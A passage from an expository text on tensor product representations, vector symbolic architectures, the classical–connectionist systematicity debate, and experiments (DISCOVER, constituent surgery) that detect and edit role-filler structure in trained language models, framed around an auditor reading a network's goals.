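| 10 | about 1,060 | about 1,390 |

A vocabulary a thousand times larger needs vectors only about a third longer. The formula assumes that the vectors are random and independent and that no item appears in two pairs, as the agent does in "The agent obeys itself." Errors become more frequent when either assumption fails.

Plate explains that one vector of 512 numbers can hold three pairs of 512-number vectors because it stores them with very poor fidelity. The sum only has to preserve enough information to pick out the three pairs from 1,024 known items, which is slightly less than 60 bits, very little for 512 numbers. According to the survey, later decoding methods have extracted up to 1.4 bits per entry.

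### Jackendoff's four challenges

Connectionists also used fixed-size codes to answer a newer critic, the linguist Ray Jackendoff. In 2002 he listed four things that any theory of how the brain handles language has to explain, and said that the usual neural networks could explain none of them. Gayler replied to each in a 2003 paper, using the notation of multiply-add-permute.

Jackendoff's first challenge was the scale of binding. His example was "The little star's beside a big star", and Gayler counted roughly 130 items and 160 relations in Jackendoff's analysis of its sound, grammar and meaning. A listener has to assemble all of these in the time it takes to hear the sentence, often in a combination never heard before. Gayler answered that a layer of multiplying units can do the binding in a single pass, without training, and works equally well for familiar and new combinations.

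The second, the "problem of 2", concerns the two stars. Adding *star* to itself gives 2 × *star*, which is one star at double strength. Binding each star to its size separates a little star from a big one, but this fails for a little star and a red star:

$$\text{little} \circ \text{star} + \text{red} \circ \text{star} = (\text{little} + \text{red}) \circ \text{star}$$

The right-hand side could also describe one star that is little and red. Gayler resolves this ambiguity by giving each object its own label, computed by permuting its description. If $g$ is the sum of an object's role-filler pairs, the object's vector is $\rho(g) \circ g$.

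The same device fixes a problem that TPRs have with two propositions. The plain sum of "the clerk obeys the manager" and "the agent obeys the operator" does not preserve who obeys whom. After labelling, the first proposition contributes a term $\rho(\text{clerk} \circ \text{obeyer}) \circ \text{manager} \circ \text{obeyed}$. Multiplying the total by $\rho(\text{clerk} \circ \text{obeyer}) \circ \text{obeyed}$ gives *manager*, whom the clerk obeys, plus noise. Smolensky's solution needed a larger vector. Gayler's keeps the size fixed but adds crosstalk because it doubles the number of terms in the sum from four to eight. Two objects with identical descriptions still get identical vectors, which Gayler considered reasonable.

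Variables were the third challenge, since a rule of grammar has slots that many different words can fill. A VSA can bind a variable to its value as it binds a role to a filler. It can also substitute one item for another throughout a structure. In the running example, multiplying either goal's vector by agent ∘ operator turns each party into the other and produces the role-swapped goal exactly. Multiplying by obeyer ∘ obeyed does the same for any two parties. Kanerva had used a similar method to transform a whole record with a single operation. It turned the record of Pat, a 66-year-old man, into a vector that differed from the record of Lee, a 66-year-old woman, in 37.5% of its bits. The next nearest records differed from that vector in 44% of their bits, so clean-up would find Lee's.

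The last challenge was that language seems to need the same structures in working memory and long-term memory, whereas ordinary networks keep working memory in activations and long-term memory in weights. Gayler replied that the real obstacle is that the activations form a vector and the weights form a matrix. In a VSA, both memories hold vectors of the same size, so they can hold the same structures.

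These answers show that the operations exist and require little computation. They explain less about how a listener understands a sentence, because something still has to determine which items to bind to which roles. Gayler acknowledged that no available system could do this for arbitrary input, and that VSAs depended on good design, whereas other networks could rely on training.

### VSAs as transformed TPRs

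Researchers who look for role-filler codes in trained networks fit the linearly transformed TPR, in which a matrix $W$ reshapes the grid of products. As McCoy and colleagues point out, all the major VSAs are special cases of it. The small example makes this easy to see. Written as a list, the first goal's TPR was (4, 3, 3, 1). The two compressions are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

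The first matrix performs circular convolution, and the second performs entry-by-entry multiplication. Binary spatter codes fit the same pattern until the majority rule rounds the sum, because rounding is not linear.

One test can therefore detect any code in the family, so a successful fit does not show which code the network uses. McCoy and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because their hypothesis concerns what the codes have in common, which is binding by multiplication and combining by addition. That is reasonable for a theory of how networks represent structure. Which code the network uses matters more to an auditor, because a compressed code generally can't be unbound exactly.

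### Why the reader needs a vocabulary

Someone who knows the roles can recover a filler's vector from a full TPR, even if nobody has seen that filler before. They may not know what it means, but they can compare it with known vectors and recognise it if it appears in another goal. From a compressed code, they recover the filler plus crosstalk. With two pairs in a ±1 code, the crosstalk is as large as the filler, and they can separate them only by using a list of candidate fillers. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025), for example, reads language models through a VSA with a vocabulary of 2,996 concepts fixed in advance.

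According to the survey, if the reader does not know the roles either, the simplest method is to try every combination of known items, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of items bound together. Researchers have developed a faster search, called a resonator network, but it too looks for combinations of vectors already in the memory.

An incomplete vocabulary is especially dangerous when researchers are looking for goals that nobody anticipated. If Mark had been missing from Plate's clean-up memory, the best match for the eater in "Mark ate the fish" would have been John, at 0.47. No fixed threshold could have rejected that match and still accepted Mark in the nested sentence, where Mark was the right answer but scored only 0.27.

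## Whether the parts of a distributed representation are real constituents

After a network adds up its bound pairs, it holds only their sum, whether it uses the full tensor product representation (TPR) or one of the compressed codes. Fodor and McLaughlin based their reply to Smolensky on this fact. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), they argued that the vectors in the sum are not constituents in the classical sense and so cannot explain systematicity.

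### Parts that are not there

The argument has four premises:

1. A classical constituent is present whenever the whole is present. Nobody can write "the agent obeys the operator" without writing "agent".
2. The vectors that add up to a TPR need not be present when the TPR is.
3. Something that isn't present can't cause anything.
4. Constituents explain systematicity only through their effects on mental processes.

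If all four are true, the parts of a TPR explain no systematicity.

The running example shows what the second premise means. A network that represents "the agent obeys the operator" has four units with the activations

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The agent's vector, (1, 2), is not among them. The operator's vector, (3, 1), is the second column, but only because the obeyer role happens to have a zero there. Guarini notes that a component can appear by accident this way, whereas a classical constituent is always present.

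Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, defends the classical side and states the third premise as "counterfactual causes cannot have actual effects". The agent's vector would have been in the units if the network had stored it alone. The network didn't store it alone, so that vector can't affect the next layer.

The objection is compatible with the matrix containing the information. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) produces the agent's vector in a separate set of units, where it can have effects. But a network that always unbound its vectors first and then worked on the results would be processing symbols in the classical way. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, concedes that such a network would in essence implement a classical system. To answer the objection, a connectionist has to show that a network can respond to the structure of a vector without first unbinding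 it.

### Chords and recordings

According to Tetzlaff, Smolensky suggested that the parts of a TPR might be like the notes of a chord. The notes' sound waves add up to one complex wave, but each note still has its own effects, since a listener can pick it out. Tetzlaff replies that sound waves pass through each other unchanged, so the notes are present in the chord and aren't an example of absent parts that have effects.

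A tape recording of the chord is a closer comparison. The tape carries a single magnetic pattern that contains none of the patterns separate recordings of the notes would have left, but suitable equipment can still recover the notes. Tetzlaff answers that the tape carries information about the chord without having parts that stand for notes. In principle, someone could record the same information by giving every type of chord its own number.

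If chords were labelled with arbitrary numbers, recovering their notes would require a separate entry for each chord, much like the list of four sentences. By contrast, the same unbinding operation recovers the obeyer from every tensor product representation (TPR) that uses the same roles. If a network's behaviour depends on who the obeyer is, and in the same way for every obeyer, the network already does most of what people mean by responding to a constituent.

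Literal presence also depends on details that make little difference to a network. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same goal has the agent's vector as its first column and the operator's as its second. This code seems to pass the test in the first premise. Yet one reversible matrix turns it into the distributed version:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

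A later layer can compute the same weighted sums from either version. Fodor and McLaughlin would have to say that the first version contains constituents that cause behaviour and the second does not. But the two differ only in how their numbers are laid out, and it is hard to see why systematicity should depend on that.

### Composition without containment

The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted that connectionist vectors don't contain their parts, but denied that compositional representations have to. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English or logical notation, every complex expression literally contains its constituents. A merely functional scheme requires only general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its constituents and recovering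 them from it.

His example of a functional scheme is Gödel numbering, a method from logic that codes each formula as a single number. If the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and *P* has the number 5, then "not *P*" has the number

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$$

Anyone can recover 3 and 5 by dividing out the twos and threes, but neither digit occurs in "1944". The same method works for the running example. Let *agent* be 1, *obeys* 2 and *operator* 3, and use them as the powers of 2, 3 and 5, in the order of the sentence. The two goals are then

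$$2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^3 = 2250 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 360$$

The number of times that 2 divides the total gives the obeyer, which is the agent for 2250 and the operator for 360.

Van Gelder summed up the connectionist position as "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He still thought the vectors had some structure. Vectors that a network builds in grammatically similar ways tend to lie close together, so a process could respond to their similarities. But he admitted that connectionists had barely begun to design such processes, and thought the best argument for the classical side was that they might never succeed in general.

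Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, agreed that a scheme can be compositional without containing its parts, and concluded that it would still be a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a classical system, syntactic structure and processes that respond to it, don't restrict how the system physically stores its symbols. The historical arguments for a language of thought don't either, so Aydede treats containment as a detail of implementation.

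On this view, Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong to tie the classical theory to the first premise. Aydede adds that they never really argued that processes can respond only to parts that are present, but asked, in effect, how else processes could work. He thought nobody yet knew whether they could work otherwise, but that a success would be a new kind of classical model rather than a rival to the classical theory.

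Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a system. An auditor can leave that question open, because someone with the right procedure can find out who obeys from either a written sentence or a Gödel number such as 2250. The sentence is easier to use because its parts are easy to see, whereas the number is useless to anyone who doesn't know the code.

### Whether a network has to expand its vectors

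In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was faulty but its conclusion was right. They had argued from a network with one unit per proposition, and extended the result to distributed networks in little more than a footnote. The extension works if two thoughts use separate groups of units, because a network could have one group without the other. It fails if both thoughts are patterns over the *same* units, since a network that can have the first pattern already has all the units it needs for the second. Chalmers found a flaw at the same step. He says the argument, taken at face value, would also rule out compositional meaning in a network that implements a classical machine, and everyone agrees that such networks are possible.

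Lormand defended the conclusion by comparing van Gelder's vectors to abbreviations. He imagined tiny people in the head who write sentences on blackboards. When they need more space, they replace each sentence with a short mark that has no parts. They can store the marks, but they must write out the full sentences again to reason with them. A network that stores compressed vectors and expands them to draw inferences would therefore still have a language of thought.

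The alternative is to link the abbreviations directly, so that one vector triggers another without expansion. Lormand argued that this gives up general rules. Such a system could learn to find the cup when it wants sugar and there is sugar in the cup, but it would have to learn separately what to do when it wants tea and there is tea in a bag. So connectionists would face the old choice between implementing a language of thought and relying on mere association.

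Lormand did allow one sort of exception, based on a drinks machine that the philosopher Martin Davies had described. The machine takes round coins for coffee and square coins for tea. Red coins buy a drink with milk, and blue coins buy one without. A machine with mechanisms for round, square, red and blue can handle all four drinks, so its abilities are systematic. But roundness and redness are properties of the coin, not parts of it. Lormand thought this could work only for very small combinations, because a single unit has few properties that can vary independently.

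The limit seems less severe for patterns over many units. The bound pairs in a fully distributed TPR also share one location, but longer role vectors allow more pairs to share it. Lormand's claim about general rules is more serious, and an experiment Chalmers had published in 1990 is directly relevant to it.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers wanted to know whether a network could carry out a grammatical operation on a compressed vector without decompressing it. He chose the change from active to passive, which turns "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

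To compress the sentences, he used the recursive auto-associative memory, a network developed by Jordan Pollack. It takes in three items of 13 numbers each, compresses these 39 numbers into a middle layer of 13 units, and learns to reproduce the original 39. The 13 numbers in the middle then stand for all three items. Because they are the same length as a single item, the network can take them as an input item when it encodes a larger structure. Van Gelder classes this memory as only functionally compositional, because analyses of its vectors found nothing that could count as the original items.

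The memory learned to store and recover all 250 sentences. Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 units each in its input, hidden and output layers, to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive version. He trained it on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. The change from passive to active also worked every time.

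This is a good reply to the claim that direct links between vectors amount to a list of separate associations. A list of 75 pairs would not have covered the other 50 sentences. The network had learned something that applied to the whole set, and the procedure never supplied it with the words one by one.

The experiment was also small. The memory had trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Each word fills its position in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random training set of 75 would almost certainly include some of them. In Hadley's terms, the test therefore required only weak systematicity. Chalmers said the experiment was unrealistic as a model of learning, because people don't need to hear more than half of the possible sentences before they can form a passive.

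Chalmers's result also doesn't prove that the second network never separated the words. The test measured only outputs, and the hidden units might have held the subject, verb and object in some scrambled form. Smolensky's matrix for swapping the obeyer and the obeyed is clearer proof that an operation can work without separating the words, because every step can be inspected. Chalmers's result shows that ordinary training can find an operation that does a similar job.

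An auditor looking for a moment when the agent's vector appears on its own might therefore find none, even in a network that responds correctly to who obeys whom. The parts could still be recoverable. In this experiment, the memory could decode every vector, although the network that formed the passives never used the decoder.

### Possible or necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin had considered networks like this one and argued that they do not explain why minds *must* be systematic, which they said a connectionist has to do. They allowed that Smolensky might wire a network so that it could represent *aRb* if and only if it could represent *bRa*. But they said he could just as easily wire one so that it could represent *aRb* if and only if it could represent *zSq*, because the architecture permits every pairing.

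Chalmers answered that systematicity must result reliably from development under normal conditions, but need not survive every change in wiring. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. A full explanation would identify a property that makes a network systematic, then show that any reasonable course of development produces that property. Chalmers acknowledged that connectionists had identified such a property but had not yet shown that development reliably produces it.

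Guarini replies that "connectionist" is too broad a term for the comparison. It covers nearly any non-classical system with many simple units, so being connectionist guarantees nothing. The tensor product architecture is much more specific, and it does guarantee that a network that can represent *aRb* can also represent *bRa*.

In 1994, Smolensky made the same complaint against the classical theory, saying that it gets systematicity by assuming it. Hadley, in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (1996), thought this unfair because classicists at least point to algorithms that work on the parts of symbols, but he thought connectionists should be free to assume suitable machinery too. He also held that the items bound into a vector can have effects by determining its mathematical properties, even if they are no longer separately present in it.

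These replies refute the claim that only classical systems can make systematicity necessary. They do not supply Chalmers's missing half. For an artificial network, that would mean showing that training tends to produce codes with reusable parts.

The two sides never settled the matter. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) answered part of a reply from Smolensky. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

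### One vector, many decompositions

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The sentence "the agent obeys the operator" divides into words in an obvious way, but many different pairs of vectors add up to the same total. This objection matters more to an auditor than whether the parts are literally present, because it concerns whether there is a fact about what the parts are.

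Let the columns of a matrix $F$ be the filler vectors and the columns of $R$ be the role vectors, in matching order. The TPR is then $FR^{\top}$, where $\top$ means exchanging rows and columns. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(FA)\,(RA^{-\top})^{\top} = F\,A\,A^{-1}R^{\top} = FR^{\top}$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged. So $FA$ and $RA^{-\top}$ are another set of fillers and roles for the same TPR, and there are infinitely many choices of $A$. Here are three decompositions of the matrix for "the agent obeys the operator":

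| First filler and role | Second filler and role |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) with (1, 0) | (3, 1) with (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) with (0, −1) | (4, 3) with (1, 1) |
| (4, 3) with (1, 0) | (3, 1) with (0, 1) |

All three give exactly the same four activations. The first was used to build the example. The other two have (4, 3) as a filler, a blend of agent and operator that the roles were supposed to prevent.

Guarini replies that the architecture settles the question. The string "Jack loves Jill" could be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a classical system divides it at the spaces because it is wired to, and a tensor product network recovers particular fillers and roles for the same reason. The comparison holds for a network like Smolensky's, whose designer chose the vectors and built the machinery that unbinds them. Nobody chose the vectors in a trained network, so an auditor has to find out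 what the wiring does.

An auditor who has found the right vectors could also mislabel the roles. For example, suppose *agent* is bound to (1, 0) and *operator* to (1, 1). If (1, 0) is the obeyer role, the goal is that the agent obeys the operator, but if it is the obeyed role, the goal is that the operator obeys the agent. Swapping the role names reverses the roles in every goal without changing the vectors, so algebra on the activations cannot reveal the mistake.

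### What could fix the reading

Looking at many inputs removes most of the freedom in the choice of vectors. If the network uses the same vector for *agent* wherever the agent appears, and the same vector for each role, then one set of vectors has to fit every sentence. The second and third decompositions already fail on "the operator obeys the agent". Swapping their fillers gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

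In this small example, three sentences are enough. To fit both role-swapped goals, $A$ must have the form

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&p\end{pmatrix}$$

which makes the new vector for the agent $p$ times *agent* plus $q$ times *operator*. Now add "the agent obeys itself". Every column of its matrix is a multiple of the true vector for *agent*, so the new vector must be one too, and $q$ has to be 0. All that remains is to multiply every filler by $p$ and divide every role by $p$, which doesn't affect who is in which role.

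A real network allows more possible decompositions, because a further matrix $W$ may have transformed the TPR, and $W$ can absorb any reversible change to the fillers or roles. The auditor may therefore never learn the "true" vector for *agent*. But the auditor can still measure how the activation vector changes when one party replaces another in a given role, which doesn't require choosing a decomposition. If replacing the operator with the agent as the obeyed party changes the activation vector by the same amount and in the same direction in every sentence, that regularity is a property of the network rather than of the auditor's description.

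An auditor can also use known sentences to name the roles. If (1, 0) goes with the clerk in "the clerk obeys the manager", the auditor will call it the obeyer role. This assumes that the network understood the sentence, which it may not have.

Two networks could produce the same matrix for every sentence but use it differently. In the first, a later component multiplies the matrix by (1, −1), and the network makes the resulting party carry out orders. The second network does the same but multiplies by (0, 1). Given the matrix for "the agent obeys the operator", the first network has the agent carry out orders and the second has the operator do so. For predicting behaviour, (1, 0) is the obeyer role in the first network and the obeyed role in the second. An auditor who named the roles from the input sentences would swap the obeyer and the obeyed in every goal of the second network.

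An auditor therefore needs to know how later processing uses each part, both to name the parts correctly and to show that they matter at all, since a decomposition can fit every input without affecting what the network does. In the transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, the hidden variables were recoverable but the network didn't make proper use of them. An auditor can test for use by changing one filler inside the vector, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the network then acts as if that party had changed. Researchers have begun to run this experiment on language models.

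## Role-filler structure found in trained language models

DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations") is a method for finding role-filler structure in a trained network's vectors and testing whether the network uses it. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Soulos and colleagues (2020) applied it to networks that carried out SCAN commands, and used the fitted vectors to change what the networks did.

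Most of the evidence about language models comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, August 2026). The paper tests whether networks develop tensor product representations (TPRs) through ordinary training, without being designed to use them.

### How DISCOVER works

The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the network and record the vector it computes for each of many inputs.
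2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the roles the vectors use, and write each input as a set of filler-role pairs.
3. Fit a linearly transformed TPR to the recorded vectors. The fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix $W$ and the shift $b$ to make the average squared error as small as possible.
4. Feed the fitted vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own vectors, and count how often it still produces the whole correct output.

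The last step is necessary because a fit can be close on average and still miss a small difference that the network depends on. DISCOVER is designed to rebuild a whole vector from an equation, whereas many other methods extract one piece of information from it.

For lists of letters, the fillers are the letters, but there are several reasonable choices of roles. Here are five role schemes applied to the list Q M Z:

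| Role scheme | Role of Q | Role of M | Role of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third |
| Right to left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and third from last | second and second from last | third and last |
| Neighbours | between the left edge and M | between Q and Z | between M and the right edge |
| Bag of words | present | present | present |

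The bag-of-words scheme gives every filler the same role. Its fitted vectors are therefore just sums of filler vectors, so the two role-swapped goals would get the same vector. The scheme serves as the null hypothesis that the network doesn't encode structure.

A good fit is informative because a TPR is very rigid once someone has chosen the roles. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors must satisfy

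$$v(\text{Q M Z}) - v(\text{Q S}) + v(\text{V S}) = v(\text{V M Z})$$

and so must every other set of lists related in this way. Nothing in the design of a neural network forces its vectors to obey such equations. The method can also fail. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues tried six role schemes on a recurrent network that read lists of digits in both directions at once, and none of the six fitted well.

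### Networks that process lists of letters

The ten small networks that learned to reverse lists of letters must have bound letters to positions, but their success didn't show how. With bidirectional roles, DISCOVER fitted them almost perfectly. Given only the fitted vectors, the output half of each network produced the whole reversed list at least 99.98% of the time. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag-of-words scheme did badly. The difference between right-to-left and left-to-right roles makes sense because the networks have to start from the end of the list.

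McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. One design was a transformer whose output half received only the vector at the first position, so this vector had to hold the whole list. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% for the other.

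The bidirectional scheme did better than the neighbours scheme in every case, even though it has only 21 roles and the neighbours scheme has 729. So having more numbers to adjust doesn't explain its better results.

Networks developed role-filler structure when their task required it. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, the bag-of-words scheme fitted fairly well. The 2018 study had found something similar in four sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector: the vectors were close to bags of words with some incomplete structural information added. The encoders' training tasks included judging whether a film review was favourable, which a system can often do from the words alone.

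### The period at the end of a sentence

A language model computes a separate vector for every token, so it has no obvious single vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the period's vector might serve this purpose, because the models they studied process text from left to right and the period is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They tested seven models with roughly 1.5 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), including versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

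First they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the period's vector alone. The network made no errors on simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker", built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs, at any of the five layers they examined in each model. They then gave it vectors computed from the fitted equation, using the roles of subject, verb and object, and it again made no errors. These vectors were therefore enough for it to tell "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain".

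This replacement test is the closest to the running example, but it doesn't identify the roles. Every sentence was active, so the subject, the first noun and the helper were always the same word, and the fit would have been just as good with the role defined in any of these three ways.

More varied sentences, some with passives or subordinate clauses, could separate word order from grammar. Roles based on word position fitted the period vectors much better than roles based on syntax. This remained true when the researchers trained new networks to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence, so they concluded that the period vectors mainly record word order. An auditor who unbound the role "second word" would get the agent from "The agent obeys the operator" and the operator from "The operator is obeyed by the agent", and would also need to recover the verb form to find out who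 obeys.

Word order may dominate such vectors, but they can also preserve who did what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, balanced so that which person came first did not indicate who was acting. A linear classifier identified the correct role from the activation vector at the end of the sentence 97.5–98.9% of the time in three models.

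Another limitation of the period experiments is that they used a newly trained network to read the vectors. They show that the vectors contain the structure, but the language model itself might not use it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

To close that gap, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b answer questions from fitted vectors. They chose six tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 becomes −11 |
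| Syllogisms | From "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", choose "No gamblers are polite agents" |
| Code execution | Apply one of two short functions to one of two lists |
| Active to passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |
| Past to present | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The spy helps the poet" |
| Statement to question | "The spy will help the poet" becomes "Will the spy help the poet?" |

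The model itself scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the rest. The researchers kept its original vectors for the instructions and worked examples because these were the same for every problem. They replaced every input vector in all 25 layers with a fitted one, starting at the first token that varied between problems. The model then generated its answer from the fitted vectors.

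The scheme that worked best assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and every earlier one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain five bound pairs, one for each word so far. Each role combined two positions, such as *subject noun, as recorded at the object noun*. The researchers used these elaborate roles because a word should affect some vectors differently from others. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" should affect the vector for "poet", which it describes, differently from the vector for "spy".

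With these roles, the model did nearly as well on the fitted vectors as on its own vectors. The largest loss in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, as did the bag-of-words scheme. A scheme based only on word position also did worse, but it came close on the three language tasks.

The arithmetic result is impressive because the model probably had to work out the product of −6 and 3 from its separate parts as it wrote its answer. The fitted vectors contain a separate term for each digit and symbol, and no term depends on the values of two numbers at once, so the vectors did not already contain the product.

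The winning scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks, which might have given it an unfair advantage. On syllogisms, though, it won with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

### Changing one part

Replacing whole vectors doesn't show that a network responds to each part separately. For that, the researchers used the editing method from 2020, which its inventors named constituent surgery. It subtracts the fitted vector for one filler-role pair from the network's own activation vector and adds the fitted vector for another:

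$$v' = v - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r)$$

In the earlier four-number example, "the agent obeys the operator" was (4, 2, 6, 2). Replacing the operator with the agent in the obeyed role adds (2, −4, −2, 2), and replacing the agent with the operator in the obeyer role adds (2, 1, 1, −4):

$$(4,2,6,2) + (2,-4,-2,2) + (2,1,1,-4) = (8,-1,5,0)$$

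The result is exactly the vector for "the operator obeys the agent". After the first edit alone, the vector is (6, −2, 4, 4), which stands for "the agent obeys the agent".

Each edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount calculated from the fitted equation, whereas some other methods copy activations from a run on another sentence.

McCoy and colleagues found that such edits worked almost every time in the letter networks that held the whole list in a single vector. In GPT-OSS-20b, they tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed a filler. For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. Edits in the code task changed which function the program called (95% success) or which list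 it applied the function to (96%).

Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the past-to-present task, this worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause sometimes required a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change. The closest worked example to a role swap is exchanging two numbers in an arithmetic expression, which succeeded 97.8% of the time.

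All these edits involved many vectors, because every token after "spy" may also encode it. Turning the spy into an astronaut in "The spy helped the poet" meant editing the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period in each of 25 layers. The researchers tested whether this was necessary by editing only the target token's own vectors. Changes of filler still worked almost as well, but changes of role succeeded much less often. In this model, a word's identity seems to be stored mostly at the word itself, while its role is spread over the tokens that follow. An auditor who inspected only the vector at "agent" might therefore learn that the agent was mentioned but miss much of the information about its role.

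The role edits could have been moving words along the line rather than through the grammar. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that shift a word by the same distance but change its grammatical role differently. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" so that it describes "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. "Librarian" is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If the edits acted only on word order, each would work equally well on the other sentence.

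Matched edits succeeded 94–100% of the time. Mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases like these, but up to 61% in sentences with relative clauses. Grammar affects how the model uses its vectors, but for some structures an edit aimed at one grammatical position also considerably affects another.

### Combinations that the fit has not seen

Accurate fits and successful edits could both come from a network with no reusable parts. Suppose a network had one vector for *agent-as-obeyer* and an unrelated one for *agent-as-obeyed*. If DISCOVER's filler and role vectors are long enough, the matrix $W$ can act as a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair. The fit would then look like a TPR but contain a list of atomic items, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would have.

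The researchers therefore fitted DISCOVER with certain pairs left out. For the letter networks, they fitted it on lists that never had an A in first place or a C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. The networks themselves had trained on these pairs, so the test measured how the networks represent familiar combinations rather than how they behave on new ones.

The best possible score without reusable parts is easy to calculate. Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the data used for the fit never include A first, C third or D fourth. The fit can still place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. With $n$ new letter-position pairs, the baseline is $1/n!$.

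| New pairs | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

A test with only one new noun-role pair is useless, because elimination always gives the right answer. A goal with two parties allows at most two new pairs, so longer lists and sentences make a much stronger test.

McCoy and colleagues first checked the test on two networks whose representations they had designed. One used a TPR, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each role-filler pair. DISCOVER fitted both well when it had seen all the pairs. When it had seen only some of them, it still worked on the TPR network but failed completely on the other.

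Almost all the trained networks resembled the TPR network. In the letter experiments, every case except the transformer that interleaved letters had fits well above the baseline for larger numbers of new pairs. The period vectors of all seven language models also passed, except in some first layers. GPT-OSS-20b passed on five of its six tasks and failed on arithmetic.

Arithmetic is an informative exception because edits to single numbers had worked 97.8% of the time. Those edits relied on a fit that included every number in every place, so they would have worked even if each pair of number and place had its own unrelated vector. Successful editing shows that a network uses a pair, but not that it builds the pair from shared parts. The arithmetic test may also have been unusually hard, because it kept three of the nine non-zero digits out of each place, while the word-list test kept 20 of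 300 nouns out of each place.

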